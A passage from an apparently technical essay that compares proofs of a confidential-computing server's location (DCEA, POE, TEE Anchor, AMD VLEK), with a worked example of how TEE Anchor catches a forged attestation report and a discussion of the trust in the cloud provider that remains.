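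The prototype supports Intel's SGX and TDX, AMD's SEV-SNP, and Arm's CCA, a similar design for confidential virtual machines. Sakurai tested the Arm version in an emulator because no production hardware was available.

### Evidence from a second chip

Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA), the design in *Proof of Cloud*, gets evidence from both a TPM and the processor. The provider issues a certificate for the TPM, and the verifier checks that both sets of evidence describe the same machine.

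In the simpler set-up, the provider runs the hypervisor and a vTPM. The vTPM and Intel's run-time registers both record how the virtual machine started, so the verifier can compare the two records. The other set-up is for a customer who rents a whole server and installs its own hypervisor. The verifier doesn't trust that hypervisor, so the evidence has to start from the hardware:

1. Intel's Trusted Execution Technology (TXT) measures the hypervisor and the vTPM program as the server starts, and records the results in the hardware TPM.
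2. The vTPM creates a signing key that works only while those records match the approved software.
3. The hardware TPM signs a hash of the vTPM's public key.
4. The confidential virtual machine puts a hash of the same public key in its own attestation report.
5. The verifier checks the provider's certificate, both sets of evidence and the hashes, and compares the start-up records.

With this second set-up, the verifier can detect a modified hypervisor on a server that belongs to the provider. A POE can't show that the hypervisor has been modified, so Rezabek and colleagues suggest using the two together.

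Comparing start-up records can't by itself identify a machine, because two servers with identical software produce identical values. To identify the machine, Rezabek and colleagues rely on the TPM's certificate and the hardware identifier in Intel's evidence. Their security proof also assumes that nobody can forge a processor's signature, but TEE.fail made such forgery possible. An attacker with a stolen Intel key might rent a server from the provider, get genuine TPM evidence from it, and forge a quote with matching values. The provider could prevent this by listing the identifiers of its own processors, an option the paper mentions, but DCEA would then depend on the same kind of list as TEE Anchor.

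The DCEA prototype runs on Intel TDX servers at Google Cloud. AMD's reports lack the run-time registers that the comparison needs. Arm's design has equivalent registers, but Rezabek and colleagues knew of no commercial hardware that implemented it.

| Proof | Who signs | What the verifier matches | Extra component to trust | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLEK | AMD, for an enrolled provider | Provider's name in the certificate | AMD's store of provider seeds | AMD SEV-SNP |
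| POE | Owner or its delegate | PIID | Signer's certificate authority | Intel SGX and TDX |
| DCEA | Provider, for the TPM | Start-up records and the hash of the vTPM's key | TPM, plus the provider's vTPM or Intel's TXT | Intel TDX in the prototype |
| TEE Anchor | Organisation that manages the server | Chip identifier | Organisation's certificate authority | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, Arm CCA in emulation |

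#### How long the checks take

Rezabek and colleagues found that a hardware TPM took about 550 milliseconds to produce a signed quote, and a vTPM took about 300. Getting the TDX evidence took another 50 milliseconds on Google Cloud, and comparing the records took about 200. They put the total at roughly 600 milliseconds.

TEE Anchor added about 5.2 milliseconds to the verification of a TDX quote and 5.5 to that of an SGX quote. Sakurai compares these times with the 550 and 300 milliseconds for the TPM quotes, but those are times for producing evidence, while TEE Anchor's are for an additional check on evidence that has already arrived. The 200 milliseconds that DCEA takes to compare records would be a closer match. TEE Anchor is probably still faster, since it doesn't need a TPM, but a company that checks each machine once at start-up would hardly notice either delay.

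### A forged report in TEE Anchor

Suppose an attacker buys an Intel server whose chip identifier is 09fe and extracts its PCK. The company with the AI model accepts only servers from its provider, which has published a TEE Anchor certificate for a chip with the identifier b4d2. (Both identifiers are invented and shortened.)

1. The attacker forges a quote with the approved measurement, the company's nonce and the attacker's own public key. They attach Intel's certificate for the stolen PCK, which contains 09fe, and a copy of the provider's certificate for b4d2.
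2. The company's verifier performs the ordinary checks, and the quote passes.
3. The verifier checks the provider's certificate. This passes too, because the certificate is genuine and the provider hasn't revoked it.
4. The verifier compares the chip identifiers in the two certificates. They don't match, so the key server keeps the key.

The attacker can try to make the identifiers match, but each attempt breaks something else:

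| Attempt | Why it fails |
|---|---|
| Change 09fe to b4d2 in Intel's certificate | Intel's signature no longer matches the certificate |
| Change b4d2 to 09fe in the provider's certificate | The provider's signature no longer matches the certificate |
| Attach Intel's genuine certificate for b4d2 | The attacker doesn't have the PCK that this certificate vouches for |

A forger can fill in the chip identifier field of an AMD report with the identifier of one of the provider's chips. Verifiers usually compare this field with AMD's certificate for the signing key, and they mustn't skip this check because it detects the forgery.

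### When a stolen key still passes

TEE Anchor rejects the forgery only because Intel's certificate ties the stolen key to a chip that the provider hasn't endorsed. Sakurai assumes this holds for any stolen key, but it doesn't hold for a VLEK, whose certificate doesn't name a chip. A thief with a VLEK could put the identifier of any endorsed chip in a forged report. The stolen VLEK would also defeat AMD's own proof of affiliation, because the key's certificate names the provider.

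This is a practical concern on AWS's shared servers, which use VLEKs. AWS's instructions use certificates for Milan processors, and Shen and Qin's attack on those chips might expose VLEKs too.

The identifier check also fails if the stolen key belongs to an endorsed chip. The Milan attack needs only software, so an intruder who takes over one of the provider's servers remotely might be able to extract its chip's seed. They could then forge reports outside the data centre that match a genuine TEE Anchor certificate. The provider could revoke that certificate, but only after discovering the theft.

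Someone could also steal the key before the provider buys the server. Sakurai excludes supply-chain tampering and physical access to the organisation's machines from its threat model, and makes the organisation responsible for both. A factory reset before deployment may help, but Sakurai leaves designing resettable identifiers to future work. Registration is also weak for Intel chips, because the tool checks Intel's certificate but not a quote from the machine. A dishonest employee could therefore register a certificate from a server at home.

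Sakurai argues that TEE Anchor also helps against diversion and relay attacks on attested TLS. TEE Anchor can stop a diversion to a server the provider hasn't endorsed. The argument about relays is weaker because it assumes that only a physical attack can expose the machine's TLS signing key. Poor random numbers could also expose the key.

### Back to trusting the provider

All these proofs depend on the provider's guards, staff and purchasing. A provider's own engineers can fit a server with equipment that records memory traffic, and the provider can still endorse it. The tenant will receive the same proof as for any other server. The proof shows that the provider vouches for the machine, which is of little use to a tenant who doesn't trust the provider.

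A reader of the Ritual engineer's essay objected that it explains why TEEs can't be trusted with very valuable secrets, especially against governments, and then recommends relying on a few cloud companies. The engineer replied that the technology fails when an attacker has the physical machine, so it is consistent to ask for proof that a known company has it instead. This is a good answer for a tenant worried about impostors, but it doesn't help one who uses confidential computing to avoid trusting the cloud company. The engineer also concedes that the threat from governments remains.

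Rezabek and colleagues rely on the assumption that a provider would lose more in reputation and future business than it could gain by attacking its own servers. That seems plausible for a large cloud with many customers, but the provider loses its reputation only if someone discovers the attack. The assumption is weaker still when the servers hold model weights, because a single set may be worth a great deal to a competitor or a state.

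A government order changes the provider's incentives and may forbid it from telling its customers. The essay cites more than 11,000 US national security letters in 2023, which can come with such a ban, but these letters are demands for records, so the figure isn't evidence that governments often order providers to tap servers. If a government did order a tap, the location proof would still pass, because the server would still be in the provider's building. Spreading the servers across several countries wouldn't protect the weights either, since each server holds a complete copy and an attacker needs only one.

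#### When the provider is a neutral party

Provider-signed proofs are more useful when the tenant and its customer distrust each other more than they distrust the cloud. *Attestable Audit* recommends a host with no reason to attack either side, and suggests cloud providers because they keep outsiders away from their machines. A model developer and a hospital could agree to run the model on such a cloud, and the developer could demand proof of location before releasing the weights. If the hospital ran the server itself, the developer would have little reason to trust the hospital's own endorsement.

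An outside group can also vouch for a server's location. The Proof of Cloud Alliance plans a shared register that links chip identifiers to physical places. Sakurai's essay describes checks that include visits by members, tamper-evident radio tags and a majority vote before a machine joins the register. According to the essay, only the checks by human witnesses were operating, and these don't scale well because somebody has to verify each processor. A visit also confirms only where the server was that day. The alliance hadn't yet deployed the continuous monitoring that could show whether anyone had since moved or opened the server.
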